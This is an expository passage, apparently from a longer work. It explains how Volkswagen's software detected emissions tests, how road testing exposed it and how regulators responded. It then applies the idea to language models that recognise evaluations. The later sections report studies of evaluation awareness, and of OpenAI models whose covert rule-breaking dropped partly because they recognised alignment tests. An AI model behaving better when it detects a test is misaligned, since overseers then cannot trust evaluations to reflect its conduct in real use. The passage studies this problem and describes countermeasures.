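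Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published speed profile with the car's wheels on rollers. The main American test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Publishing the profile lets independent laboratories repeat the test, but it also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. In the version they describe in most detail, it worked like this:

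1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. Most ordinary trips met these conditions too. If they held, the car began in its low-emission mode.
2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance it had covered with upper and lower limits for each stored test at that moment.
3. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched it to road mode, which reduced the emission controls.

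The software treated each trip as a test until something ruled that out. The threshold for following the cue was low, so even a small chance of a test made running clean worthwhile. Running clean for the first few minutes of a shopping trip did Volkswagen little harm, while running dirty during a test could have lost it permission to sell the car.

The method became more precise over time. Software documents from December 2006 contain no stored test profiles, those from May 2007 contain five, and those from January 2009 contain seven. Then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers began to suspect that the low-emission mode was damaging parts of the exhaust system. In 2014 they had cars start in road mode instead and switch to low-emission mode when the software detected a test. They also added a check of the steering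 wheel angle to identify tests more reliably.

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch wrote the code for Volkswagen's emissions defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it. Their automated search flagged possible defeat devices of this type in 406 of 926 software files.

Other manufacturers have used simpler cues. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and it was always off during tests. The Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than the European laboratory test lasts. Contag and colleagues consider this a defeat device, the legal term for a system that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

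### Measurements on the road

Researchers found the mismatch when they put measuring equipment in the cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesels over five routes in California. The legal limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
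| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| C | at or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | not tested |

The two cars with high emissions on the road both met the limit comfortably in the laboratory. The study identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) links these two to Volkswagen. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx than cold ones, so the starting conditions can't explain the gap. Thompson and colleagues caution that three cars can't represent all diesels, but the tests did compare each Volkswagen's emissions on rollers with the same car's emissions on the road.

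The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while its employees offered innocent technical explanations. On 18 September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and to pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, for a total of about $34,000 per car.

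### Changing the test

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) attributes the scandal to the use of a single, precisely defined test, which software could trivially be programmed to recognise. One remedy is to vary the test. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a car driven through the old European laboratory cycle and then through two altered versions, with speeds always within 15 km/h of the original. One version hardly changed the car's NOx emissions. The other raised them to 3.24 times the original figure, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. This increase doesn't prove that the software identified the test, since frequent changes of speed can also raise emissions, but it does show that the official result is a poor guide to emissions in very similar driving.

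Since September 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic, using portable measuring equipment, as well as an improved laboratory test. The European Commission had been working on such a road test since 2007, long before the scandal, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023).

The laboratory limit for diesels is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times this on the road, or 168 milligrams, because portable equipment is less precise. The factor later fell to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams. The Joint Research Centre tested about 90 cars approved under the road rules, and all complied. Most diesels approved earlier had emitted far more than their limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. The centre helped to develop the road test, so it isn't disinterested.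 Its finding covers only the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules define.

Regulators began to examine the rule the software followed as well as its results. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) called for closer supervision of manufacturers' emission control strategies before approval. A newer European standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines*. Its detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover on-board systems that monitor emissions, so regulators will depend less on a few staged drives.

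### What a test can guarantee

A test governs behaviour in ordinary use only as far as the subject can't tell the two apart. Suppose an ideal observer sees one input, equally likely to come from a test or from ordinary use, and identifies its origin correctly with probability q. Then, for any fixed policy,

misbehaviour rate in use − misbehaviour rate in tests ≤ 2q − 1.

One could guess an input's origin from the subject's behaviour, answering "use" when it misbehaves and "test" when it doesn't. If the misbehaviour rate is higher by g in use than in testing, this guess is right with probability ½ + g/2. No guess can beat the ideal observer, which is right with probability q, so g can't exceed 2q − 1.

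If the observer is right 55% of the time, the subject can misbehave at most 10 percentage points more often in use than in tests. If the observer is always right, as when the test follows a published speed profile and there is enough time to compare the input with it, the test guarantees nothing about ordinary use. The "input" here includes everything the subject has observed so far, so a long test is usually easier to identify than a short one.

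A subject that can't identify tests might still misbehave all the time and accept the consequences. The same threshold as before determines whether behaving well is worthwhile, but p is now the share of occasions that are tests, b is the penalty avoided by behaving well in a test, and c is the cost of behaving well outside a test. If one trip in 10,000 is a test and clean running costs 10 cents a trip, the penalty for failing has to exceed about $1,000. Rare tests can therefore work if they look like ordinary use and failing them is expensive. Volkswagen's eventual penalty per car was much larger than $1,000, but its software could identify the tests, so the company avoided failing them for years.

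### Language models that recognise evaluations

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the legal concept of a defeat device to AI. A defeat device requires a means of detecting a test, a change in behaviour when a test is detected, and a resulting gap between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. A language model can detect a test without changing its behaviour in response.

Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or real use. They scored the models on the measure Gillis used for proxies in lending, where guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

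This score can't exceed 1 − 2(1 − q)², so a score of 0.83 means that q is at least 0.71 for those transcripts. Tests made from such material could not rule out that a model misbehaves 42 percentage points more often in use than in testing. This figure does not measure any model's actual behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models with probes, the simple classifiers that Slocum and colleagues used to study implanted beliefs. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it. As with the implanted beliefs, the probes may also have picked up differences in style, such as length or format.

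Developers also report evaluation awareness in their own models, but their figures are hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that some measure what a model represents internally, while others measure what it writes or does. A model may therefore recognise tests much more often than it mentions them in its written reasoning. The paper also cites evidence that larger models recognise tests more often, so the problem is unlikely to go away by itself.

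Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested for alignment, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests instead of better behaviour. The tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so neither rate estimates how often such actions occur in ordinary work.

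A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, through the selection by weak oversight that Bergemann and colleagues describe.

### Selection, design and learning

The time a subject takes to adapt depends on how its policy changes.

| Route | Example | Pace | Who or what a regulator can act on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | tea tortrix | high control in year 4, less than half by years 14 to 16 | the cue and the breeding population |
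| Design by an interested party | Volkswagen | five stored tests added within five months | the company, its engineers and their code |
| Learning | language models | within a training run | the training, the tests and the limits on use |

Selection was slow at Shimada, even though the moth has several generations a year, and a regulator that keeps measuring can notice the change in time. It can alter which moths do best, though it can't deter them. In the crosses made by Tabata and colleagues, few hybrid males responded to the incomplete blend, so most sons of a resistant moth and an ordinary one will behave like ordinary males. Leaving some fields untreated would supply ordinary mates and might delay resistance, as it does for crops engineered to kill insects. Pausing the treatment might also help, because resistant males are worse at detecting faint natural trails. There is less evidence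 for either measure than for the full blend.

Designers can work around a signal much faster. Volkswagen sent its steering-wheel check to cars already on the road in a software update, and told regulators that the update improved durability and emissions. Programmers can likewise make many computers ignore congestion signals at once. But designers can be fined or prosecuted, and they leave behind documents and code. Contag and colleagues estimate that analysing a software file with their method is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. But the method looks for code that makes comparisons with driving profiles, so it would miss a device like Fiat's, which relied only on time.

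A system can learn to get around a signal as quickly as someone could design it to, without anyone intending the result, so there may be no document showing intent. Inspecting the code is also less useful, because a model's policy is spread over billions of parameters. Penalising a model is riskier than penalising a company. Training a model on the failures that tests reveal may reduce the misbehaviour or teach the model to recognise the tests, and its score on those tests would improve either way.

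Developers can check for this by keeping some tests out of training and drawing test material from real use, which brings q closer to one half. They can also measure recognition alongside behaviour and give less weight to good results on tests the model recognised. In persuasion theory, a designer can protect a learning receiver by choosing its learning algorithm, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for how a large language model will treat a test. Limits on outputs, such as CaMeL's check on an email's recipient, remain useful because they apply to every action, whether or not the model recognises a test.
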